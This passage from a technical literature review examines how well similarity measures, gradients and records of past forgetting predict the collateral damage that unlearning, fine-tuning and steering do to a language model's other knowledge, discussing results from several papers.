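Su and colleagues also tested how well centroid comparisons alone predict damage. They ran this test only for Llama, with the same cross-validation, and reported rank correlations.

| Algorithm | Centroids only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The other features add nothing for UNDIAL but help considerably for gradient ascent and NPO, so similarity between the average texts is only part of what the auditor uses.

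An even simpler forecast would be a label that records whether the two sets share a topic. In the full grid of 100 forget sets and 100 evaluation sets, a tenth of the pairs do. If all of those pairs showed more damage than any other pair, the label would have a rank correlation of $\sqrt{3 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}$, or 0.52. This is higher than the 0.27 that the formula for fact edits gives, because the label leaves pairs tied where a score would put them in a random order. The damage in the two real groups overlaps, so the label would do somewhat worse, but it could still come close to the full auditor. Su and colleagues do not report this baseline, so we can't tell how much a precise distance adds to knowing the topic.

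The same paper reports much higher rank correlations, up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both models. These are the best results among the three regressors for each combination, but picking the best of three doesn't easily explain the difference between 0.59 and 0.86 for UNDIAL on Llama. All three regressors had a cross-validated R-squared of at least 0.76 in that case, which fits the higher correlations better.

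Su and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have pooled all the pairs for the higher figures and averaged over smaller groups for the lower ones. If so, the lower figures are more relevant to a developer who already has a forget set and wants to know which other knowledge unlearning it could damage. The higher figures would partly reflect differences between forget sets, which matter to someone choosing among several sets.

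### Similarity inside the model

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) examines the model's representations. Its benchmark takes facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense relations. For each fact to forget, it includes facts about the same subject that the model should keep. The answer to a kept fact must be more than three links from the answer to the forgotten fact in the graph, and the two facts must involve unrelated kinds of relations. For example, a model that forgets which prize Einstein won should still know where he was born.

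Despite these precautions, the model's representations of the facts were still similar. The cosine between questions to keep and questions to forget averaged 0.55, and only 31% of pairs were below 0.5. Dahal and colleagues sorted the questions to keep by their average cosine with the forget set and compared the lowest and highest quarters. After unlearning, the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.85 in the least similar quarter, where the cosine averaged 0.48, and 0.75 in the most similar quarter, where it averaged 0.61.

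This suggests that representations contain information about damage that distance in a knowledge graph misses. But the evidence is thin. Dahal and colleagues don't give each quarter's probability before unlearning, and the model may already have been less sure of the more similar questions. They also leave out the two middle quarters, the correlation and the name of the algorithm, so it is unclear how well the cosine would rank individual facts.

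They support the finding with a lemma about how far representations move. If the update $\Delta\theta$ moves the forgotten item's representation $z_i$ by $\Delta z_i$, a neighbour with representation $z_j$ must move by at least

$$\lVert\Delta z_j\rVert \ge \lVert\Delta z_i\rVert - L\,\lVert z_j - z_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the effect of an update can vary from one representation to another. Close neighbours therefore can't stay still. In the discussion of their results, however, Dahal and colleagues treat this as a limit on how much distant facts can move, which it is not. The corresponding upper limit has a plus sign in place of the minus, so it becomes looser with distance. The lemma explains why nearby facts are at risk but gives no assurance about distant ones.

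### Damage measured against a retrained model

Su and colleagues measure damage against the original model, whereas Dolgova and Stich, in their experiments with image classifiers, again measure it against a retrained one. When they deleted the digit 9 from a handwritten-digit classifier, the digits closest to 9 in the model's representations lost the most accuracy relative to the retrained model. This happened with both gradient ascent and random-label unlearning, as their theory predicts.

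In a harder test, they deleted half of the couch training images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of small photographs. The retrained model could still recognise many of the deleted couches because it had learned from the other half. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Deleted couches | Remaining couches | Test couches | All retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
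| Retrained | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 99.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 98.6 |
| Random labels | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 94.6 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 99.4 |

Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the remaining couches by a third, although it looks almost harmless in the last column. Accuracy ended up about the same on the couches it was supposed to forget and those it was supposed to keep. When Dolgova and Stich grouped all images by cosine similarity to the average deleted couch, the gap from retraining grew with similarity, for both training and test images. They show this only in charts and don't calculate a correlation. The most similar images include the other couches, so some of the trend may come from sharing a label with the deleted images.

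They propose a remedy called Local Teacher Distillation. They argue that the damage comes from training the model towards the wrong targets. The ideal target for a deleted image is whatever the retrained model would predict, and random labels are far from that. To approximate this target with less compute, they find the 1,000 retained images most similar to the deleted ones and train a small network, the teacher, on those images alone. The teacher then labels the deleted images with probabilities, such as "probably a bed, possibly a chair", and they train the original model on these labels and the retained data. The method took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining and about 2 for gradient ascent.

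In an ablation, Dolgova and Stich replaced the 1,000 nearest images with random ones or the most distant ones. Accuracy on the remaining couches hardly changed (97.6% and 96.2%, against 97.4%). But accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20% and 16%, far below the retrained model's 47%, and accuracy on test couches fell by about 5 points. So choosing similar images mainly helps the model treat the deleted images as a retrained model would. It does little to protect the retained training images, which the model keeps training on in all three versions.

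The method also has limits. When 90% of the couches were deleted, accuracy on the remaining ones fell to 76%, whereas retraining kept it at 99%. Because the method relies on one average representation, Dolgova and Stich recommend first splitting a varied forget set into clusters.

They decide how many neighbours the teacher needs by taking one gradient-ascent step on a copy of the model and measuring how much accuracy drops at each level of similarity. This trial step could itself serve as a forecast. It requires no retrained model or archive of past runs, and it measures the change directly, so it captures differences in direction and fragility that a cosine leaves out. They found that the most similar images lost disproportionately more accuracy after this step, as after full unlearning, but they did not test how well each image's drop predicts its final damage.

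### The spread of the forget set

All these comparisons relate the forget set to something outside it, whereas Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *UPCORE*, examined the forget set on its own. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn one topic at a time and measured the variance of the model's representations of each topic's questions, using the second-to-last layer's vector at the last token of the question. The model had less general ability after unlearning topics with higher variance (correlation −0.71).

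Two other candidates, the model's confidence in the forget-set answers and gradient similarity, failed to predict the damage. Each had a correlation of −0.02 with it. But the test of gradient similarity was narrow. It compared the forget set with MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from dozens of subjects, to predict the drop in the overall MMLU score. Averaging the gradients of so many unrelated questions removes most of the detail that might show which ones are at risk. The result casts doubt on gradient similarity as a forecast of general damage, but it doesn't show whether gradients can identify the facts that will break.

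Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, offer another reason why gradients may predict poorly. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the average gradients of the loss on the forget set and the retain set. Suppose a developer limits the length of each update and asks for a share $s$ of the largest rise in forget-set loss that an update of this length could achieve. Their condition for unavoidable damage to the retain set then amounts to

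$$\cos(g_f, g_r) > \sqrt{1 - s^2}$$

Plain gradient ascent raises the forget loss as fast as possible, so $s = 1$ and any positive cosine causes harm. At half that speed, the developer can avoid harm to first order as long as the cosine is below 0.87. At a tenth of the speed, the threshold is above 0.99. The same two gradients can therefore lead to damage under plain ascent but not under an algorithm that adjusts its updates to protect the retain set. Patil and colleagues trained on a retain set alongside the forget set, which could have weakened any link between damage and gradient similarity. The condition covers only one small step and the average loss on the retain set, so unlearning can still damage individual facts without raising the average loss.

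Dolgova and Stich's theory suggests that variance might matter because a varied forget set spans more directions and so can overlap with more of the retained points. Patil and colleagues used their finding to choose which examples to unlearn. Their method, UPCORE, finds outliers with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features. Points far from the rest end up alone after few splits. The outlier score of a point $d$ is $2^{-h(d)/c(n)}$, where $h(d)$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate $d$ and $c(n)$ is the number needed for a typical point in a set of size $n$. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of the forget set and unlearned the rest.

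The table gives results for ten epochs of gradient ascent on topics from CounterFact. The first three columns show overlap with the correct answers, and the last combines several scores on facts outside the forget set.

| Forget set used | Forget set | Neighbouring facts | Retain set | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Complete | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
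| Random 10% removed | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Outliers removed | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Patil and colleagues preserved far more general utility by removing outliers from the forget set than by removing the same number of examples at random. This is an intervention rather than a correlation, so it is good evidence that outliers contribute to the damage, but it is weaker evidence that variance is the reason. As they removed more of the forget set, its variance fell almost linearly, but the trade-off between forgetting and utility improved most with the first 10%, dipped at 20% and levelled off after 30%.

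Pruning did little to protect neighbouring facts, which were almost entirely lost in every version. Patil and colleagues left the outliers out of gradient ascent, but the model still forgot them almost completely. Its overlap with the correct answers fell from 1.00 to 0.05. Gradient ascent seems to remove nearly everything within a topic, which leaves few differences for a similarity score to predict.

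Su and colleagues found the opposite relationship between variety and damage. In their regression, the coefficient for similarity among the forget set's own passages was positive, so more uniform sets did more damage once the other features were taken into account. The two results are hard to compare because Su and colleagues use a text encoder and divide the damage by the strength of forgetting, while Patil and colleagues use the model's own representations and a fixed number of epochs. Until someone measures both kinds of variety in the same runs, a developer shouldn't rely on the direction of either result.

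### Same topic or same wording

When the forget set consists of questions, shared syntax may matter more than shared topic. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) describes three kinds of neighbour that a forgotten person can have. Forgetting that the historian Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence could affect facts about Florence, facts about other Italian historians, or questions with the same syntax. For example, forgetting "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" could affect "When was Donald Trump born?". According to the paper, Chang and Lee found that questions with the same syntax suffer the most, more than those about related entities.

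Takahashi and colleagues found nearly the reverse for ROME, which mainly broke facts about the same subject. The difference makes sense because ROME's update depends on the subject's key, while unlearning by gradient descent trains on every token of the answer, and every word of the question can influence the update. The question about Trump also asks for the same relation as the one about Varchi, so we can't use this example to separate the effect of wording from that of meaning.

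The effect of wording may grow when many questions share a template. Suppose a question's representation consists of two perpendicular parts of equal length, one for the person and one for the wording. Two questions then have a cosine of 0.5 if they share either the person or the wording, but not both. Now suppose a developer makes a model forget 20 people using one question template. Averaging the 20 representations preserves the wording part, which they share, but shrinks the person parts, which differ. A question about someone else in the same words has a cosine of 0.69 with this average, while a differently worded question about one of the 20 people has a cosine of 0.03. If the developer had used a different template for each person, a question about someone else in one of those templates would have a cosine of only 0.11 with the average.

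Research on relearning provides further evidence that wording matters. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues studied what kind of harmless training brings forgotten knowledge back. They made a Llama-2-7B model forget ten of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, a question-answering benchmark. Then they trained the unlearned model on one of two sets of questions and tested whether it could again give the forgotten authors' full names. One set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, phrased like the test questions. The second set was about twice as similar to the test questions (0.45 against 0.23), measured by edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another.

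Under all three unlearning algorithms tested, training on questions with the same form but about other authors recovered more names than training on questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the forgotten authors recovered nothing, even though those questions contained the authors' names. Training on the questions about other authors recovered names within a few steps.

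Yoon and colleagues also rechecked an earlier benchmark, BLUR, which had concluded that training on texts about the forgotten topic restores the most knowledge. BLUR had trained longer on some sets of texts than on others, and with equal training, the advantage of related texts largely disappeared. In a Harry Potter test, meaningless text ("Lorem ipsum") restored about as much knowledge as passages about Harry Potter.

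Relearning differs from collateral damage, but the two are connected because, by the first-order argument, items that help each other in ordinary training harm each other under gradient ascent. Yoon and colleagues report that questions with the same form as the forgotten ones were much closer to them in the unlearned model's representations and gradients. So the findings on wording are consistent with similarity inside the model being a predictor, but they show that this similarity can differ from what a person would call related. However, the model may have recovered some names because relearning restored a general tendency to answer questions about full names, which unlearning had suppressed, and not because particular facts are linked.

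Yoon and colleagues' remedy is to paraphrase the forget set into many forms before unlearning. They report that this suppresses relearning, speeds up forgetting and eases the trade-off with the model's other abilities. Their method varies the wording but keeps the facts the same, so it need not conflict with UPCORE, in which Patil and colleagues make the forget set less varied by removing the questions that the model represents most differently. A single variance combines both kinds of difference, so a developer can't use it to decide which of them to reduce.

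The choice of similarity measure also determines which kind of damage a forecast can detect. Developers usually train sentence encoders to place texts with the same meaning close together, so an encoder may put Varchi nearer to other Italian historians than to a question about Trump's birthday. This matters less for Su and colleagues' passages, because Wikipedia prose has no fixed template. An activation cosine at the last token of a question can reflect the whole wording, while CLaRE's cosine misses any wording after the subject's name. If the forget set consists of questions, a developer can check for damage to similarly worded questions without a similarity score by asking the same questions about people unrelated to the forget set.

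## Forecasting what fine-tuning makes a model forget

Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks provides the strongest evidence so far against using similarity to forecast damage. In a comparison of 85 tasks with more than 140,000 documents, no measure of similarity between task and document reached a correlation of 0.1 with how much the model forgot. What the model had forgotten after fine-tuning on other tasks was a better predictor.

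### Correcting one error at a time

Jin and Ren's study, in which correcting a model's answer to a question about public relations flipped its judgement about weight-loss questions, was also an early attempt to forecast forgetting. They trained a model on questions it had answered wrongly, one at a time, for 30 steps each, or 100 if they trained only the output layer. They then retested it on 3,600 examples from 36 tasks it had learned earlier. It forgot between 1% and 10% of them.

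Jin and Ren's simplest forecaster flags the examples that the model most often forgot after earlier corrections, regardless of the new question. Another assumes that logit changes on the corrected question carry over to other examples in proportion to how similar their final-layer representations are to the question's ("logit-change transfer"). They also trained two forecasters on the outcomes of earlier corrections. One learns how much of the logit change carries over. The other learns a new representation of each example, takes the inner product of two of these representations, adds a term for how often the model has forgotten the example before, and converts the sum into a probability.

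The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weight matrices while leaving the original weights fixed.

| Forecaster | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5 Large, output layer only | FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | FLAN-T5 Large, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequency of forgetting | 55.8 | 60.0 | 43.9 | 48.4 |
| Logit transfer, fixed similarity | 43.3 | 68.4 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
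| Logit transfer, learned similarity | 57.2 | 61.1 | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Learned similarity and past frequency | 67.2 | 67.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| Learned similarity without past frequency | 66.5 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 50.4 |

The fixed similarity works when only the output layer trains because the kernel then depends only on the final representations $h$. For an answer of one token, it reduces to

$$\Delta f(x') = \frac{h(x')\cdot h(x)}{h(x)\cdot h(x)}\,\Delta f(x)$$

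The forecaster adds these changes to the old logits and checks whether a different answer now ranks first. Jin and Ren attribute the remaining errors to the first-order approximation and to taking more than one training step. But with plain gradient descent, the formula would hold for any number of steps, because the logits depend linearly on the output weights. An adaptive optimiser could make the formula fail, and so could their shortcut of storing only the 100 largest logits per token.

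When all the weights train, $h(x')$ changes too, and the earlier layers contribute overlaps that the final representation doesn't show. The predictions in this setting, with an F1 score of 12.7%, are close to useless, because flagging every example as forgotten would score $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of examples the model forgets. That is between 2% and 18% for the forgetting rates in this study.

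A learned similarity does better because Jin and Ren fitted it to the forgetting that occurred, so it doesn't have to match the final layer's geometry. It can also learn which examples are easily forgotten, even without the explicit frequency term. It beat simple counting by 11 points for BART0 but by only 3 for FLAN-T5 Large with all weights trained. On kinds of task the forecaster had not seen, the learned similarity alone scored 35 for BART0, well below the 46 from counting. Combining the two gave 50, so the learned similarity did add information about new tasks.

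Forecasts also became outdated as corrections accumulated. In a longer series on FLAN-T5 Large, the combined forecaster's F1 fell from 40 after ten corrections to 12 after 200. Adding up the forecasts from all earlier corrections raised the final F1 to 23.

### 85 tasks and 141,876 documents

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, then moved from single questions to whole tasks. They used OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its training data are public, so they could measure forgetting on the kind of text the models had learned from. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each of 85 tasks, such as translation, summarisation and question answering, and recorded the rise in log-perplexity on each of 141,876 passages from the pretraining data. The results form a matrix of about 12 million entries, with a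 row for each task and a column for each passage.

They then correlated the entries for OLMo-1B with four measures of how a task relates to a document.

| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words, with rare words weighted more | −0.049 | −0.035 |
| Final-layer representations | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Document gradient and actual weight change | −0.003 | −0.009 |
| Document gradient and task gradient | 0.061 | 0.052 |

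The result for the actual weight change is the most surprising. This measure uses the finished run, so it isn't a forecast, but for a small enough change it should match the rise in loss almost exactly. If the calculation was accurate, even perfect knowledge of the update would not have helped, because the first-order approximation must have failed.

Compression may have contributed, though. Jin and Ren shortened the gradients by random projection, which saves storage but adds an error of roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ to a cosine, where $d$ is the number of values kept. With 10,000 values, the error is about 0.01. In a model with a billion parameters, the cosine between a document's gradient and the weight change could easily be smaller than that.

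Theory predicts that forgetting between compatible tasks peaks at intermediate similarity, which may instead explain the results for text and representations. Jin and Ren can't rule this out because they do not plot forgetting against similarity. They also pool all the tasks, although some cause much more forgetting than others. A separate correlation for each task would show whether similarity can at least be used to rank documents by their risk of being forgotten after one fine-tuning run.

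### Documents that are fragile whatever the model learns

Jin and Ren next looked for patterns in the matrix itself. The simplest possible pattern gives each task $i$ a severity $\alpha_i$ and each document $j$ a fragility $\beta_j$, and approximates the forgetting as

$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i\,\beta_j$$

If this rank-1 approximation were exact, every harmful task would damage the documents in the same order, and tasks would differ only in how much damage they did. The rank-1 approximation explained more than half of the variance in the OLMo models. A rank-3 approximation, which adds two more products of this kind, explained at least 69%.

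These patterns are unlikely to be noise. Three patterns fitted to 85 rows of random numbers would explain only about 3.5% of the variance. When Jin and Ren repeated some of the fine-tuning with a different random seed, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.94.

The additional patterns depend on the task. In OLMo-7B, one involves pages from the programming forum Stack Overflow, which the model forgot less after learning to summarise and more after learning certain paraphrasing tasks. Most of the others did not match any particular type of document. In OLMo-1B, one pattern was strongest for three tasks that all ask whether one sentence follows from another. Similar tasks can therefore damage the same documents, even if the tasks don't resemble those documents. Similarity between tasks can help forecast forgetting, but only with a record of earlier fine-tuning runs.

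How much a few patterns explain depends on the model and the training. In a comparison on 19 tasks, a rank-3 approximation explained more than 88% of the variance for the older Pythia and MPT models, about 75% for OLMo-7B and about 65% for the newer OLMo2. Raising OLMo-7B's learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.000005 increased forgetting and raised the variance explained from 75% to 96%. Harsh fine-tuning seems to cause a similar pattern of forgetting across documents whatever the task, so there is less for similarity to explain.

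Jin and Ren suggest that forgetting is more complicated in newer models because these models can already do more of what a new task requires. They tested this idea on small networks that had learned to recognise handwritten digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. Rank 1 explained about half of the variance in forgetting when the networks trained on another rotation within this range, and more than 80% when the rotation was outside it. The largest language model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so fragility may matter less in today's leading models.

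Other researchers have also found items that are consistently fragile. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) compared image classifiers fine-tuned with different random seeds. The rank correlation between two runs' lists of fragile images was between 0.37 and 0.59, and it was about 0.15 lower when the runs used different types of network. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern for safety training. Models fine-tuned on data with different proportions of harmful examples lost their safe responses to many of the same prompts.

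Models that perform equally well now can differ in how much they forget after further fine-tuning. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text about music and then on text about chemistry. For some of the models, pretraining had included part of the music data. All the models had nearly the same loss on music right after the music training, but those with earlier exposure forgot less of it after the chemistry training. A developer who measures only the current loss would miss this difference, which a record of past forgetting could reveal.

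### Filling in the missing entries

Jin and Ren used these patterns to forecast forgetting with matrix completion, a technique online shops use to recommend products from incomplete ratings. Suppose a developer has measured how much a model forgets each of four documents after fine-tuning on each of three tasks. For a new task, the developer measures forgetting for only the first two documents.

| Task | News article | Forum page 1 | Novel | Forum page 2 |
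|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Paraphrasing | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Summarising | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| New task | 4 | 5 | ? | ? |

The first step is to find the patterns in the complete rows, and two are enough here. The first is each document's general fragility, which is 2, 1, 3 and 2 from left to right. The second is an extra sensitivity that only the forum pages have, with values of 0, 1, 0 and 2. Translation has a weight of 1 on general fragility and 0 on the extra sensitivity. In the same order, the weights are 1 and 1 for paraphrasing, and 2 and −1 for summarising.

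The second step uses the two measurements to find the new task's weights. The news article gives $2\alpha_1 = 4$, so $\alpha_1 = 2$. The first forum page gives $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 5$, so $\alpha_2 = 3$.

The last step is to forecast the missing values, which are $3 \times 2 = 6$ for the novel and $2 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 10$ for the second forum page. A forecast that only scaled each document's average past forgetting to fit the two measurements would give about 8 and 5, wrongly predicting more forgetting for the novel than for the forum page.

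The real version uses five patterns and measures 30 randomly chosen documents. Because there are more measurements than unknown weights, it finds the weights that best fit all the measurements. Jin and Ren also tried two simpler methods. One adds a fixed severity for each task to a fixed fragility for each document. The other is a nearest-neighbour method, which averages the results of past tasks that had similar effects on the 30 documents. For comparison, they adapted a similarity forecaster from their earlier study and trained it on text embeddings.

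Each cell in the table gives the result for familiar kinds of task, then for new kinds. The first four columns show the typical error in the forecast rise in log-perplexity (lower is better). These errors appear to be rescaled, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The last column shows the F1 score (higher is better) for forecasting which questions the model would stop answering correctly.

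| Method | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B | MPT-7B | OLMo-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-Instruct, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity plus fragility | 2.81 / 2.81 | 7.40 / 5.83 | 13.33 / 10.02 | 15.57 / 38.90 | 55.8 / 43.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.79 / 2.84 | 7.33 / 5.83 | 12.80 / 7.71 | 14.30 / 38.77 | 56.9 / 44.1 |
| Five patterns | 2.80 / 2.82 | 7.14 / 5.76 | 10.41 / 7.03 | 13.74 / 40.47 | 58.2 / 42.9 |
| Text embeddings | 2.81 / 3.53 | 7.44 / 6.16 | 13.86 / 10.59 | 13.94 / 41.22 | 55.5 / 43.0 |
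| Matrix completion and embeddings | 2.76 / 2.76 | 7.09 / 5.75 | 10.20 / 7.00 | 13.25 / 40.36 | 59.4 / 43.0 |

Jin and Ren's table only partly supports their conclusion that matrix completion consistently beats the embeddings. The advantage was large for MPT-7B, where the five-pattern method had a quarter less error than the embeddings on familiar tasks and a third less on new ones. For OLMo-1B on familiar tasks, all the methods were within 1% of one another. For OLMo-7B-Instruct, two of the three matrix methods had larger errors than the embeddings on familiar tasks. All the F1 scores were far above the 6.4 that random guessing achieves.

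The last row helps show whether similarity adds anything once fragility is known. Jin and Ren combined the methods by training the embedding forecaster to predict matrix completion's errors. This reduced the error by 0.7% to 3.6% on familiar tasks. On new kinds of task, it helped in some cases but raised the error for OLMo-7B-Instruct. They suggest that text similarity may catch specific conflicts that a record of past forgetting would miss, such as two documents that contradict each other.

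Unlike the embedding method, matrix completion requires measurements on 30 documents after the model has trained on the new task for at least a few steps, so it is not strictly a pre-edit predictor. It mainly saves the developer from retesting the model on everything it once learned.

### Replaying the examples at risk

A developer can use a forecast by replaying the examples the model is predicted to forget, which means mixing them into the new training data. In their first study, Jin and Ren tested this on a series of corrections and gave each method the same number of examples to replay. The table shows the percentage drop in accuracy on earlier tasks.

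| Examples replayed | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | FLAN-T5 Large, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.27 | 5.46 | 3.30 |
| Random | 5.77 | 3.27 | 1.13 |
| Often forgotten in the past | 4.65 | 1.49 | 0.63 |
| Chosen by learned similarity and past frequency | 1.63 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Actually forgotten | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

With LoRA, the learned similarity raised F1 by only about 5 points over counting, but using it to choose examples for replay cut the model's accuracy loss to a fifth of the loss with counting. A forecast used for replay doesn't need to find every example the model would forget, since replaying some of them may protect others. When all of FLAN-T5's weights were trained, counting already gave nearly all of the benefit.

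In the association study, Jin and Ren replayed eight documents every 32 training steps, favoring those forecast to be forgotten most. They measured forgetting on 10,000 documents they never replayed. Replay guided by the five-pattern forecasts reduced forgetting significantly more than random replay in most settings. Choosing documents by gradient similarity did no better than choosing at random, which fits the weak correlation between gradient similarity and forgetting.

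They obtained these forecasts in two ways. The more accurate method fine-tunes the model once to measure the 30 documents, then starts again with replay, which doubles the amount of training. The other method uses a single run. It replays random documents for the first tenth of the run, measures the 30 documents, and makes its forecast for the remaining steps. This method beat random replay significantly in three settings.

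But replay did not prevent a much larger loss of ability. After fine-tuning on four tasks, OLMo-7B-Instruct's score for following instructions fell from 39.9% to 21.0%. Replaying random documents left it at 21.0%, and replaying those forecast to be forgotten brought it to 21.1%. The differences on other standard benchmarks were also too small to be significant.

### Tests on newer models

At least one paper appears to contradict the finding that gradients barely correlate with forgetting. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families on four question-answering benchmarks. They trained each model on the questions it had answered wrongly and checked which of its correct answers it then forgot. They computed the inner product between the gradient of each correctly answered question and the average gradient of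 the training questions. They kept only the questions with a negative product, for which first-order theory predicts a rise in loss.

Forgetting was concentrated in the one-third of these questions with the most negative products. Qwen2.5-3B forgot 118 general-knowledge questions in that third and none in the third with products closest to zero. The most negative third had more forgotten questions in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, although the difference was small for Llama 3.2-3B on medical questions (32 versus 28).

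But an inner product also grows in magnitude with the length of the question's own gradient, which tends to be large when the model is unsure of the answer. Yang and colleagues' most negative group may therefore consist largely of questions that any training would put at risk. This could reconcile their result with Jin and Ren's. If the gradient's length predicts forgetting and its direction adds little, forgetting will be more common among questions with large products of either sign, and the correlation over all pairs will be close to zero. Comparing questions with strongly positive and strongly negative products would show whether this explanation is right, but Yang and colleagues left out the positive ones.

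In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) show how gradients can be accurate and still fail to predict forgetting. They used LoRA to fine-tune models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on new facts, and tracked a margin for each fact the model was supposed to keep. The margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer, and the model has forgotten the fact when the margin falls below zero. They shifted the parameters slightly in eight directions taken from the margins' gradients, repeated the training each time, and measured how the margins changed.

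These measurements predicted the effect of other small shifts almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But all five of Su and Zhang's preregistered predictions about forgetting failed. In one case, a score had ranked facts by prediction error with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.08 on new facts. The predictions seem to have failed because forgetting a fact took too large a parameter change. In Qwen3-0.6B, the change was about 18 times larger than the largest one at which they had checked the approximation.

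Su and Zhang could still identify facts that were safe. For each fact, they compared how far its margin stayed above zero in a trial run with a limit on how much its changing response to shifts could move that margin. The models forgot none of the 1,436 facts whose margin stayed above zero by more than this limit, across up to 32 repeats of the training in each of 112 conditions. Where the limit was at least 16 times the margin's distance from zero, the models forgot 63% of the facts at least once. The test uses each fact's response during training and doesn't compare the fact with the new material. It takes about as much computation as 38 training runs, so it makes sense only for someone who will repeat the same update many times.

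The training settings can matter as much as the data. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and measured nine earlier abilities. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1 point less on the new task but kept 9 points more of its earlier performance. The training data were the same, so a similarity score computed from the data and the original model would have given the same forecast in both cases.

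When Joshi and colleagues varied the settings for a science task, most of the nine abilities rose and fell together. This may be partly because they varied how strongly the model trained on one task, which would tend to move all abilities together. As with the 30 seed documents, a small set was enough to stand in for the whole. Three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, were enough to pick the same settings as all nine, and this also held for tool use and legal questions. Averages can also hide which items a model loses, because questions that go from wrong to right can cancel out those that go from right to wrong. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) therefore counts the two separately.

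Researchers have had little success finding warning signs of forgetting that don't require testing the model's old knowledge. Joshi and colleagues compared runs that forgot catastrophically with runs that didn't, and found no noticeable difference in how far the weights moved or in the loss on the new task. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that the average cosine between a model's final-layer representations provided little signal about forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning changed the model's predictions on the new training data. Larger changes correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each correlation was based on only six models.

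A more direct way to forecast forgetting is to run a short trial. *TuneAhead* (2026) describes a forecaster that fine-tunes the model for a few steps and measures how much its performance drops on an unrelated task. The paper calls this early drop surprisingly predictive of the final damage. One unrelated task can't show which facts or documents are at risk, but a developer could run the same trial and test a sample of them.

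## Steering: evidence on side effects and their forecasting

Steering adds the same vector to a model's activations whatever the prompt, so every input receives the full change. The effect varies with how strongly each output depends on the added direction. With fact edits and unlearning, by contrast, similarity between two inputs can help predict how much of a change aimed at one reaches the other.

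Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the effect on the logits $o$ for a prompt $x$ as

$$o(x, v, \alpha) \approx o(x, 0, 0) + \alpha\, J_\ell(x)\, v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ its strength, and $J_\ell(x)$ the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations at layer $\ell$. The same reasoning applies to any score for a behaviour. If $g_j(x)$ is the gradient of the score for behaviour $j$ with respect to those activations, weak steering changes the score by about $\alpha\, g_j(x)\cdot v$. The similarity that matters is therefore between the steering vector and the directions that other behaviours depend on.

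This effect need not be symmetric, unlike the first-order effect of a training step. Suppose politeness has the steering vector (1, 0) and the gradient (1, −1), while formality has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient (0.5, 1). Each vector raises its own score. Steering towards politeness raises formality by 0.5 per unit of strength, but steering towards formality lowers politeness by 0.2. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.6 in both cases, so it can't predict both effects.

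### Benchmarks of side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models of up to eight billion parameters to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias. They used five steering methods and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Their score for side effects is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\,(y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

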